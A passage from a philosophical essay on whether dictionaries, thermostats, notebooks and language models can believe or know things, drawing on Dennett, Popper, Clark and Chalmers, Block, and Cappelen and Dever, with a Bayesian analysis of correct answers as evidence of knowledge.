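The same calculation works for the driver. Suppose she plans to take a detour because she thinks the bridge is closed, and the detour will waste 20 minutes if she is wrong. If she would spend at most 5 minutes finding out, her degree of belief that the bridge is closed is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

What a person does depends on her goals as well as her beliefs. A driver who thinks a bridge is closed will avoid it if she is in a hurry, but will head for it if she wants to photograph it empty. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Roughly, a person believes that p if she is disposed to do what would get her what she wants, supposing that p and the rest of her beliefs are true. She desires that p if she is disposed to do what would make p true, supposing that her beliefs are correct. Because each definition depends on the other,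 we can learn little from a single action. A driver who takes a detour may think the bridge is closed, or she may think it is open but like the view from the other road. We have to see what she does in many situations to tell which.

The navigation program combines information about the road closure with a destination, and it selects a different route if either changes. It meets the requirement in this limited way. However, a user supplies the destination, and arriving there does not benefit the program.

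### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers who agree on most of these marks still disagree about what a belief is. On a representational account, to believe that p is to have an inner representation of p that plays the right role, which includes entering into reasoning and guiding action together with desires. The best-known version, Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, holds that these representations are built from parts, much as sentences are built from words. On this kind of account, the sign has no belief because its representation plays no role in the sign, and whether the program has one depends on whether its map entry plays a rich enough role.

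Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe that p is to fit, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that we associate with believing it. This dispositional account makes no assumptions about what is in the head. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed is disposed to avoid it when in a hurry, to say that it is closed, to feel surprised on seeing traffic on it, and to draw the obvious conclusions. People can fit the pattern partly, and if a driver tells her friends that the bridge is closed but keeps setting out toward it, there may be no simple answer to whether she believes it. The program fits only a small part of the pattern, since it is never surprised and makes no plans of its own.

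In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an "intentional strategy" for predicting behavior. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if those beliefs were true. Dennett claims that anything much of whose behavior we can reliably predict this way is a believer. It believes that p if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes the belief that p.

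Dennett denies that this view makes beliefs exist only in the mind of the person attributing them. He imagines Martians who can predict human behavior by calculating the motion of every particle. Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, and a human onlooker hears her tell her husband to buy wine on his way home with his boss. The onlooker predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian can predict the same thing only by calculating far more, including how the car will slow down to avoid a collision on the way. The onlooker's success would seem magical to a Martian who had never thought of people as having beliefs and desires. Dennett concludes that descriptions in terms of belief and desire capture a real pattern in what people do, which the Martian would miss.

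The representational account might explain how brains produce this pattern. Dennett notes that adding a tenth more inputs or tasks to an engineered system tends to make it many times more complicated, yet a brain of limited size keeps learning new words, skills and theories. It must represent things in an economical way that it can extend indefinitely, and language is the only system we know of that works like that. Dennett thinks some loose version of the language-of-thought hypothesis will prove correct. But he regards it as a scientific guess about how believers work, and thinks we can be sure that people have beliefs without knowing whether the hypothesis is true.

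### The thermostat and the lectern

Very simple devices are the hardest cases for these accounts. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he credits a simple thermostat with exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not understand the concept of "too cold".

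McCarthy judges an ascription of beliefs by several criteria. The beliefs should be consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences, and change sensibly with observation and reasoning. They should also help to explain behavior as the pursuit of goals. If two ascriptions explain a machine equally well, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs. This rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone, because they would not help to explain anything it does.

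McCarthy admits that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without mentioning beliefs. But his description in terms of beliefs covers all thermostats, however they measure temperature, and it can help with repairs. If someone has cut the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because this directs the repairer's attention to the wires. This is a good reason to talk that way, but saying that the thermostat is registering the temperature correctly could help the repairer just as much.

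In one passage, McCarthy suggests that a trip-planning program might deal with the information in books by ascribing to them "a passive form of knowledge", but he says little about what this would be. By his own criteria, a book should have no beliefs, since it does nothing that a belief would help to explain. The program only needs to treat the book as a source of information.

Dennett also calls the thermostat a believer, but he thinks even McCarthy's three beliefs may be too many. An engineer could attach the same control mechanism to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the water level or the speed, so at most the thermostat believes that something is too far one way or the other. Dennett then imagines giving it a camera that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December,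 and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which real representation begins, and thinks human beings are much further along the same scale.

Dretske uses the thermostat to illustrate how reasons cause behavior. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he holds that a belief's function is to indicate the conditions in which a certain behavior will follow if the right desire is present. A thermostat works in a similar way. A strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch at a point that depends on the setting. The strip has the function of indicating the temperature, so by Dretske's definition it represents the temperature. But the thermostat learned nothing. Engineers connected the strip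 to the switch because *they* knew what its bending indicated, whereas the rat with the lever acquired the corresponding connection through its own experience. For Dretske, the thermostat therefore has a representation but no belief.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a different test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*: an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is worth having when it unites behavior that nothing else unites. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers them all, but in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat's behavior already has a single mechanical explanation, because the switch closes every time for the same reason. Bennett still sees something in common between a thermostat and a thinking agent. In *Folk-Psychological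 Explanations*, he says that a thermostat, unlike a vending machine, illustrates how a thought and a want together lead to behavior.

Bennett's test explains better than Dretske's why the simple thermostat is a poor candidate for belief. If thermostats grew on trees, no engineer would have assigned their strips a function, but it would be just as pointless to explain their behavior by beliefs. The test also allows that Dennett's improved thermostat might pass, since it keeps the room warm in many different ways. The navigation program is harder to judge. A passenger who doesn't know how it works can predict its directions by supposing that it believes the bridge is closed and wants the fastest route, which is enough for Dennett to call it a modest kind of believer. But a single procedure for finding the smallest total time accounts for every route it selects, so it is doubtful that the program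 passes Bennett's test.

On Dennett's view, it may seem that anything could count as a believer. He raises this worry himself, about the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. Suppose we say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by applying the strategy to it. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and we invented a belief and a desire to fit.

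His reason for excluding the lectern also excludes the dictionary. We can predict that the entry for "vixen" will still read "a female fox" tomorrow without supposing that the dictionary believes its definitions and wants to share them, because printed text doesn't change. When the strategy does produce a new prediction about a dictionary, that prediction is likely to be wrong. For example, it would have led us to expect the dictionary to drop "dord" as soon as an editor found the mistake.

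### Knowing without believing

If a dictionary has no beliefs, it has no knowledge, provided that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford challenged that principle, which is step 3 of the argument from correct answers to belief, in *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966). In his main example, a man called Jean insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him anyway, he gets several dates right, including the year Elizabeth I died, though he thinks he is guessing. He had once learned these dates and had forgotten learning them. Radford thought that Jean knew when Elizabeth died but did not believe that she died then, since he had no confidence in his answer.

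Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel put cases of this kind to members of the public in *Knowing That P without Believing That P* (2013). In their version of Radford's case, Kate has studied hard for a history exam but panics and writes down the right date, thinking she is only guessing. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said that she knew the date, while 37 percent said that she believed it. In another case, Ben has learned that the bridge on his way to work is closed but absentmindedly drives toward it. Respondents were also more likely to say that he knew the bridge was closed than that he believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowing is more a matter of capacity and believing more a matter of tendency. Ben has the capacity to take account of the closure, but this morning he shows no tendency to do so.

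David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer defend the principle in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2013). They distinguish beliefs a person has in mind from beliefs stored and available to recall, and argue that knowledge requires only the stored kind. When they worded their questions to bring out this sense, people generally said that the examinee did have the belief. The reply is convincing for Ben, who will remember the closure as soon as anyone mentions it, but less convincing for Kate, because directing her attention to the date does not make her any surer of it.

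Even if Radford is right that someone can know something without believing it, his example gives little support to the idea that a dictionary knows things. Kate lacks confidence in one date, but she studied it, her memory of it produces her answer, and she has many beliefs about queens and exams. None of this is true of a dictionary. But Radford's example, like Williams's machine, makes it harder to infer belief from knowledge.

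### Knowledge as information that guides action

Stalnaker has proposed a simpler definition of knowledge that does not mention confidence or justification. On this definition, to know something is to have information and be able to use it to guide one's actions. L. A. Paul takes up the definition in *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (January 2026) and uses the term "instrumental belief". This minimal kind of belief need not involve conscious thought or the ability to give reasons. The rat that presses the lever when the light is on would presumably have it, as would Ben, who can use what he has learned about the bridge even though he is not using it.

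A definition that includes rats may also include things that most people would exclude, such as search engines. A search engine stores copies of web pages and an index that lists the pages on which each word occurs. When someone types a question about the bridge, the engine uses the index to find relevant pages, ranks them and displays the results. If one of the stored pages carries the information that the bridge is closed, the engine contains that information too, and it uses information to select what to display. The definition may therefore imply that the engine knows that the bridge is closed.

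Even on the thin definition, the search engine does not know that the bridge is closed. It ranks a page highly because the page contains words such as "bridge" and "closed" and because many other pages link to it, and it would treat a page about the bridge's reopening the same way. At most, it has instrumental knowledge of which pages contain which words. The navigation program, by contrast, reroutes drivers because the bridge is closed.

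Whether the program therefore knows that the bridge is closed depends on what counts as guiding its own actions. In an earlier article, Ilker Yildirim and Paul proposed that language models gain "instrumental knowledge" by learning to produce the next word. Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that this treats language models as agents, when they are only models. The objection suggests a stricter reading of Stalnaker's definition, on which only agents can have knowledge because only agents act. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models have tacit knowledge, a different kind that philosophers have usually discussed in connection with states like a speaker's stored grammar.

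On the stricter reading, the navigation program does not know that the bridge is closed, because only the driver acts on the closure. If selecting a route counts as an action, the program does know, but then there is equally good reason to say that a thermostat knows the room is cold when it turns on the furnace.

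## Whether books, libraries and notebooks can hold knowledge

People often say that a library contains a lot of knowledge, and some philosophers think this is literally true. If these philosophers are right, a dictionary may contain knowledge even though it has no beliefs.

### Popper's knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued that there is "knowledge without a knower". In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) divided things into three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Knowledge in the subjective sense, according to Popper, is a state of mind or a disposition to act. But when an examiner certifies that a thesis is a contribution to knowledge, the word refers to something in the third world. Popper called this objective knowledge and held that it does not depend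 on anyone's believing it.

Popper supported this with two thought experiments. In both, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everything people have learned about them. In the first, the libraries survive, people can still learn from them, and civilization eventually recovers. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery takes many thousands of years. He thought the comparison made it clearer that the contents of books are real and partly independent of us.

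His opponents regard books as a way to express thoughts and produce similar thoughts in others, and they can explain the comparison just as well. In the first experiment, civilization recovers because the survivors read the books and learn what is in them. If the libraries survived but nobody could learn from them, civilization would do no better than in the second experiment. So people badly need records, but it doesn't follow that a record is knowledge before anyone reads it.

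Popper also argued that a book is still a book if nobody reads it, just as a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. He thought it doesn't need an author either, since a computer might print a table of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries might receive the table but find it too cumbersome to use. Perhaps nobody will ever look at most of the figures, but Popper held that each contains objective knowledge. In his view, it is enough that someone *could* understand the table, such as visitors from space who decipher it after the human race has died out.

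The table may contain figures that nobody has ever thought of, which is a good reason to think that a book can contain more than its author had in mind. Popper made the same point about prime numbers. People invented the sequence of whole numbers but had to discover which of them were prime.

However, "knowledge" in this sense means something close to content. Popper said that a book's objective knowledge may be true or false. By that standard, even the false entry for "dord" was objective knowledge. He also said it was "of no interest" whether he was entitled to call the figures in the table "knowledge".

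So Popper does not contradict the claim that a dictionary knows nothing. He would say that it contains objective knowledge, but that such knowledge has no knower. He also defined this kind of knowledge so that it doesn't require belief, which means a dictionary can contain it without believing any of it.

Popper was mainly arguing against epistemologists. He thought they had missed scientific knowledge altogether by studying what people know and believe, since scientists often propose theories without believing them. Haack, in *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject*, replied that Popper's own fallibilism requires a knower. Fallibilism, roughly the view that we could always be mistaken, seems to conflict with the view that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. Haack's solution was to treat fallibilism as a claim about people's liability to error, not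 about whether the things they believe could have been false. A fallibilist theory of knowledge must therefore give a central place to the people who are liable to error.

Popper's logarithms illustrate this well. If a figure in the table is correct, it could not have been otherwise, so nothing about the figure itself is fallible. The calculation can go wrong, or the printing, or the judgment of someone who accepts the result. Popper summarized the growth of knowledge in a formula:

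P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Scientists begin with a problem (P₁), propose a tentative theory (TT), eliminate its errors through criticism and experiment (EE), and arrive at a new problem (P₂). A book can contain the theory, but somebody has to find the errors. In *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, Haack (2019) used the ideas of Michael Polanyi, author of *Personal Knowledge*, to correct distortions that she thought Popper had caused by leaving out the knower.

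### The paper that everyone forgot

Alexander Bird, in "Social Knowing" (2010), attributes the knowledge in journals to the scientific community. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, describes the two cases Bird relies on. Dr. Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery and dies without telling anyone. Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. No living scientist has either result in mind. Bird holds that the community still knows Dr. N.'s result, because publication made it accessible, but never knew Dr. Q.'s. If he is right, what a community knows does not depend only on what is in its members' heads.

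Bird does not think that a community knows whatever is on its shelves. On a reconstruction that Povich takes from Jennifer Lackey, a community knows that p if and only if p is true, the relevant members can get access to the information that p, and the community meets three further conditions:

1. It characteristically produces statements or other things that can be true or false.
2. It has procedures whose function is to make these more likely to be true.
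3. It uses them in acting or in further inquiry.

Unlike Popper's objective knowledge, knowledge in Bird's sense has to be true, and it has to belong to something that can know. Bird argues that scientists depend on one another because of how they divide their work, and that this dependence makes the community a subject in its own right. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, he draws on Émile Durkheim's sociology to explain when a group can be such a subject.

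Lackey, in *Socially extended knowledge*, denies that the community knows Dr. N.'s result. Her first argument, as Povich reports it, starts from the principle that if someone knows that p, it is reasonable for them to act as if p. Communities act only through their members. Suppose the community approves a drug that is safe only if Dr. N. was right. Nobody involved is aware of her result, so the approval is reckless even if the drug is safe. Since it is not reasonable for the community to act as if Dr. N. was right, it does not know that she was.

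Povich replies that acting on what one knows is different from merely acting in accordance with it. A person may know something and yet assert it for reasons unrelated to her knowledge, and her assertion is then unreasonable too. The community acts on Dr. N.'s result only if her paper plays some part in its decision. Povich imagines a computer system that searches old papers for statistically sound results and passes them to a second system, which recommends drugs to develop. The second system recommends a drug because of Dr. N.'s finding, and an official who has never heard of her clicks "approve".

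This shows that a forgotten paper could guide a community's decisions, but only with machinery that Bird's case lacks. Without that machinery, a lot depends on whether anyone would find the paper when it mattered. If researchers routinely search the literature before they test a drug, and the search would turn up Dr. N.'s paper, the paper works somewhat like a memory recalled when needed. If it is in a volume that no index covers, the community has little more than a chance to learn what the paper says.

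Lackey thinks Dr. N.'s forgotten paper gives the scientific community only an opportunity to know what it reports. Suppose a friend's written confession to a crime is lying unopened on your desk. You do not know that your friend committed the crime, though you could find out by opening the letter. Povich objects that this comparison assumes what Lackey needs to prove, and he compares the paper instead to a memory that someone has not called to mind. It favors Povich that the paper presumably went through the journal's checks before everyone forgot it, whereas you have never read the letter.

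Lackey has a stronger argument. Suppose that most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr. N.'s result, agree on it at conferences, and approve drugs that depend on it. Lackey says this new belief would defeat the community's supposed knowledge, meaning it would remove the justification for it. Povich answers that the supposed knowledge may instead defeat the new belief, because the community could have discovered its error by consulting its own literature. That is a good reason for the community to give up the belief, but it doesn't show that the community already knows better. Similarly, a doctor might confidently prescribe the wrong dose of a drug and never look at her old lecture notes, which give the right one. She ought to look at them, but as things stand she doesn't know the right dose.

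Even if Bird is right, the knower is the community, not the paper. English speakers might collectively know the meaning of a word they had all forgotten, if a good dictionary still listed it. The dictionary would be part of how they knew it, but that would not make it a knower.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a written record can be part of what a single person believes. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people believe most of what they remember without thinking about it at the time. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He also hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook,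 and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him from the skin inward, but who once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto and his twin have different beliefs about where the museum is, even though their brains are identical.

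The obvious reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the museum's location only when he read it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, answers that we could equally say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she normally uses her memory without thinking about it. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so Clark thinks adding a belief about where the address is stored is no more plausible in his case.

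Clark and Chalmers list four features of the case that make it natural to count the entry as Otto's belief:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when the information in it would be relevant.
2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

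They consider the first three crucial but are less sure about the last, because people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Access need not be perfect. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her beliefs while she is asleep, and she still has them.

### Is the notebook part of Otto's mind?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that one thing does not become part of another just by interacting closely with it. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle. They accuse Clark and Chalmers of overlooking this when they conclude that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he relies on it.

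To decide whether it is, they say, we need to know what makes a process mental. They propose that a mental process must be of a certain causal kind and involve some meaning that doesn't come from convention. The meaning of the words in the notebook comes only from convention. The brain also processes information quite differently from notebooks and other devices. For example, human memory has regularities of its own, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best.

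Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa that the joke about the pencil misses the point. He claims that the notebook is part of a larger system, Otto, and that Otto has the belief, not that the notebook itself thinks. Similarly, a single neuron in a monkey's visual system may be part of what enables the monkey to think there is a spiral in front of it, though nobody supposes that the neuron thinks so.

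On derived meaning, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of printed pages that they can later call up and read. We would surely count these images as part of a Martian's memory, although the words in them have only conventional meaning. Clark thinks it is enough if stored words can connect with states that have meaning of their own, as the words in Otto's notebook do whenever he reads them. Menary adds that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of what gives any state underived meaning. On differences in processing, Clark points out that the brain's own processes may be just as varied. Conscious seeing, for example, may work very differently from the use of vision to control fine movements.

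The Martians make it hard to exclude the notebook merely because it contains ordinary writing. But Otto's entry combines less readily with other beliefs than Inga's memory does, and that difference matters for belief. If Inga hears on the radio that 53rd Street is closed for a parade, she may realize at once that the museum will be hard to reach. If Otto hears the same announcement, the entry has no effect on his thinking until he opens the notebook at the right page. He will probably do that before he sets out, and can then draw the same conclusion, but he will miss many other connections that Inga would make without looking for them. His entry is therefore less like an ordinary belief than Clark and Chalmers suggest, though it guides much of what he does.

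Their view also allows one person to serve as another's notebook. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name. He and his wife Nell attended 36 college championship finals in a row, and she recognized people for him in the crowded hotel lobbies. Nell Wooden knew the names herself, but a notebook that did the same job would know nothing. So even if something helps make up a person's beliefs, it may or may not have beliefs itself.

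### A dictionary as someone's memory

Clark says a book in his home library does not count as part of his beliefs. The four features of Otto's case help explain why an ordinary dictionary doesn't count either, and what would have to change for it to count.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Dictionary on the shelf | Dictionary its owner always consults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | No | Yes |
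| Information is directly available | Yes | Only at home | Yes |
| Owner automatically accepts what it contains | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Owner accepted the information earlier, and it is there for that reason | Yes | No | No |

The shelf dictionary does best on trust, since most people accept its definitions without question. But its owner talks and writes all day without opening it. If someone asks her what an unusual word means, she is likely to say she doesn't know. Clark and Chalmers treat such an answer as a sign that the information in a personal organizer is not clearly among its owner's beliefs, and the same applies to the dictionary. Consulting it now and then is not enough either. Clark and Chalmers would be much less likely to credit Otto with a belief about the museum if he had looked it up in a guidebook just once.

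Suppose an illness has left a woman able to remember only the most common words. She carries a pocket dictionary everywhere, checks it before she uses or explains any other word, and accepts whatever she reads in it. If constant use, easy access and automatic trust are enough for belief, she believes every definition in the dictionary, including thousands she has never seen. On that view, if the dictionary repeated the mistake about "dord", she would believe that "dord" meant density before she had ever come across the word.

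This is hard to accept, which is a good reason to require that she accepted the information at some point. She would then have beliefs only about words she had already looked up. Suppose she looked up "vixen" last year and has since forgotten what it means. Her situation is now much like Otto's, except that a lexicographer wrote the entry. That difference can hardly matter, since a nurse could have written in Otto's notebook for him. So if Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, she believes that a vixen is a female fox, and her having this belief depends partly on the printed entry. The belief would still be hers, though, and she would be the one mistaken if the entry were wrong.

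## Whether correct answers are evidence of knowledge

Correct answers can be evidence of knowledge even though dictionaries and tracks supply them without knowing anything. Cappelen and Dever infer from ChatGPT's answers that it has knowledge, and from its knowledge that it has beliefs. These inferences belong to a larger network of connections between mental features. Whatever answers questions performs actions, whatever performs actions has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals. Anyone who grants that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France can therefore follow these connections to the conclusion that it has beliefs, goals and plans.

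### Adam and the examiners

Cappelen and Dever consider an opponent, the "atomist", who accepts that language models answer questions but will not conclude anything further. Adam, an atomist, asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude tells him it is Madrid. Adam accepts this as an answer to his question, but he does not think Claude knows which city is Spain's capital.

They reply that if Adam refused to count correct answers as evidence of knowledge, he would struggle to work out what other people know. Teachers find out what students know by setting exams. If someone can tell us who directed *Pierrot le Fou*, we go back to that person with other questions about French film. If Adam accepts such evidence about people and rejects it only for Claude, he is guilty of special pleading unless he can name a relevant difference. He also has trouble explaining why Claude keeps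 getting things right. If Claude knows geography, we can expect more correct answers about geography, but on Adam's view each one looks like a fluke.

The comparison with exams is weaker than it looks, because an examiner wants to find out whether a student has learned some history, not whether the student has a mind. Examiners also forbid books and change the questions every year, because a student could otherwise get full marks by copying or by reciting last year's answers. So even a person's correct answers are strong evidence of knowledge only when the examiner has ruled out other ways of producing them. They may still be poor evidence of belief, since Stella, the creationist teacher, could pass an exam on evolution without believing in it.

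Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and put our success rate well above 99 percent. They hold that we are more likely to be wrong about whether a bird is a robin than about whether it has a mind. Since many people who talk to chatbots judge that the chatbots say and believe things, Cappelen and Dever count this as strong evidence that chatbots do.

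They consider the worry that perhaps we detect people and animals, which happen to have minds, rather than minds themselves, so we can learn little about chatbots from our good record. They answer that we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But fiction writers tell us that these creatures have minds, so fiction shows only that we can follow a story about a strange mind. We built up our good record at a time when nothing without a mind could hold a long conversation, which changed only recently.

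### What cancels the evidence

Cappelen and Dever imagine a man standing over a corpse with a knife. He remains the obvious suspect as long as his innocence is merely possible. But suppose the room turns out to be a mortuary and the man a pathologist. Pathologists routinely stand over corpses with knives, so we now have a well-supported explanation that doesn't involve murder, and the knife is no longer a reason to suspect him.

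The work of the dictionary's definers and printers explains its accuracy in this way. Given that work, we would expect the entry for "vixen" to be right whether or not the book knew anything. The accuracy isn't a fluke either. Adam could predict that the dictionary will be right about other words, because the same careful people wrote those entries. So someone who denies that a source has knowledge can still explain its answers and rely on them.

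Correct answers can be evidence of knowledge even when someone else's knowledge helps to explain them. A teacher's knowledge helps to explain why her pupil answers correctly, but the pupil may know the answers too. The dictionary is different because the last step in making it only copies sentences, and a copy of a true sentence is true whether or not anything understands it. If a pupil can only repeat the teacher's sentences, we are similarly unsure whether the pupil knows the answers.

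A good explanation of a system's answers that does not involve knowledge would cancel the evidence they provide, even if it left open whether the system knows anything. Similarly, the pathologist can remove the suspicion that the knife raised without proving the suspect innocent. Cappelen and Dever set the skeptic the harder task of identifying a feature that people have, showing that nothing without it could have mental states, and then showing that language models lack it. The skeptic would have to do all this to prove that a model has no mind.

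### A machine that looks up everything it says

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that copies all its conversation. A large team of programmers lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for an hour whatever the person types, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the cleverness of any pun it makes is a programmer's.

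A two-way radio also gives sensible replies without any intelligence of its own, but only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers never hear the questions, because they finished their work before the conversation began, just as lexicographers finish theirs before anyone opens the dictionary.

Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He seems to be a genius until we find out how he does it. His moves are then no evidence that he plays well, because they reflect only his opponents' skill.

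Block would credit a machine with its own intelligence if engineers had given it general methods for learning and solving problems. Our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped to produce it. He thinks we need to know how a system produces its answers before we can tell whose intelligence they reflect.

The machine could never exist in practice. Block considers an objection that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. The number of possible conversations is then

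(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the view that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. This is a good answer to that view, but Cappelen and Dever do not hold it. Against an argument from evidence, the size of the list matters, and it helps their side. No real store can contain a reply to everything that someone might ask, so a real system that copes with questions nobody anticipated must be doing more than looking up replies.

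*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. This is hard to accept when the machine's every reply makes sense. The claim is more plausible for stores that people can build, because these fail when a question goes beyond what they contain.

### Old questions and new ones

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much the choice of questions matters. Imagine a sealed box that answers questions about some subject. It contains either a store of answers or something that knows the subject, which we can call a knower. The rule is

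odds of a knower after an answer = odds before × P(answer | knower) / P(answer | store)

Suppose that a store of information and a knower are both right 95 percent of the time on questions whose answers are in the store. A correct answer to such a question multiplies the odds that the answerer is a knower by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so even a thousand correct answers would leave those odds unchanged.

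Now suppose that on new questions the knower is right 80 percent of the time and the store only 10 percent. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of a knower by 0.8/0.1, or 8, so three correct answers to independent questions multiply them by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. If the odds started at 1 to 99, a probability of 1 percent, they are now 512 to 99, a probability of about 84 percent.

Mistakes also affect the odds of knowledge. A knower gets a new question wrong 20 percent of the time and a store 90 percent, so one mistake multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. Three successes and a mistake would leave the odds only slightly better than even. Cappelen and Dever object to critics who conclude from a chatbot's blunders that it has no mind, pointing out that children talk nonsense and adults reason badly. The calculation partly supports them, because a mistake is evidence against knowledge but enough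 good answers can outweigh it.

The factor of 512 is so large because a plain store rarely answers new questions correctly. Successes are weaker evidence against a store that does better. Suppose the box may instead contain a store that fills gaps by blending its answers to similar questions, and that this works 60 percent of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, so it would take 22 successes in a row to multiply them by as much as three did before.

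We may also be wrong about which questions are new. If each question we think is new has a one-in-five chance of already being in a plain store, the store will give the right answer 27 percent of the time and the knower 83 percent.

| Rival to the knower | Rival right on "new" questions | Knower right | Three successes multiply the odds by | Odds of a knower, starting from 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
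| Plain store | 10% | 80% | 512 | about 5 to 1 |
| Plain store, one question in five not really new | 27% | 83% | about 29 | about 1 to 3.4 |
| Store that fills gaps | 60% | 80% | about 2.4 | about 1 to 42 |

The questions must also be independent. If all three are rewordings of a single question, a store that happens to get one right will get the others right too. Three correct answers then multiply the odds of a knower by 8 instead of 512, which brings them to only about 1 to 12.

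As the store gets better at filling gaps, it becomes less clear that it lacks knowledge. To answer new questions as well as an expert does, it would have to represent how the facts in its subject are related. People might then agree about what the store contains and still disagree about whether to call it knowledge, and more correct answers would not settle that disagreement.

### Are language models like libraries?

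The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology", like writing, print or libraries. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues develop this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through the technology. If they are right, we can explain a model's correct answers much as we explain a dictionary's: people knew the facts and wrote them down, and the model makes what they wrote available to others.

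But Farrell and colleagues also compare a model to a market, where a price sums up information scattered among many buyers and sellers, none of whom has all of it. They do not think a model simply retrieves text. This makes their view more plausible, but it complicates the explanation of correct answers. If a model correctly answers a question nobody has answered before, we can't say somebody knew the answer and the model passed it on. We would need to know how rearranging what people wrote could produce a new truth.

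Researchers can test their view, which implies that models should be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the comparison with libraries and markets in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain why a language model is not literally Block's machine. Models memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only so much, and they produce text that is not in their training data. A more careful skeptic says that models interpolate, handling a new case only if it is similar enough to cases in the training data. This is roughly the store that fills gaps. As evidence, skeptics cite tests in which small changes to a task's wording made a model's performance collapse. Millière and Buckner also warn that test questions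 may have been in the training data, the problem in the middle row of the table. They recommend carefully controlled tests with new questions and research on the models' internal mechanisms.

Interpolation is a much better rival explanation of correct answers than plain storage, but skeptics need to say in advance which questions count as similar to the training text. Developers train models on so much text that almost any question resembles something in it. If skeptics decide this only after a model has answered, no correct answer could count against their view.

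### A new name for Robespierre

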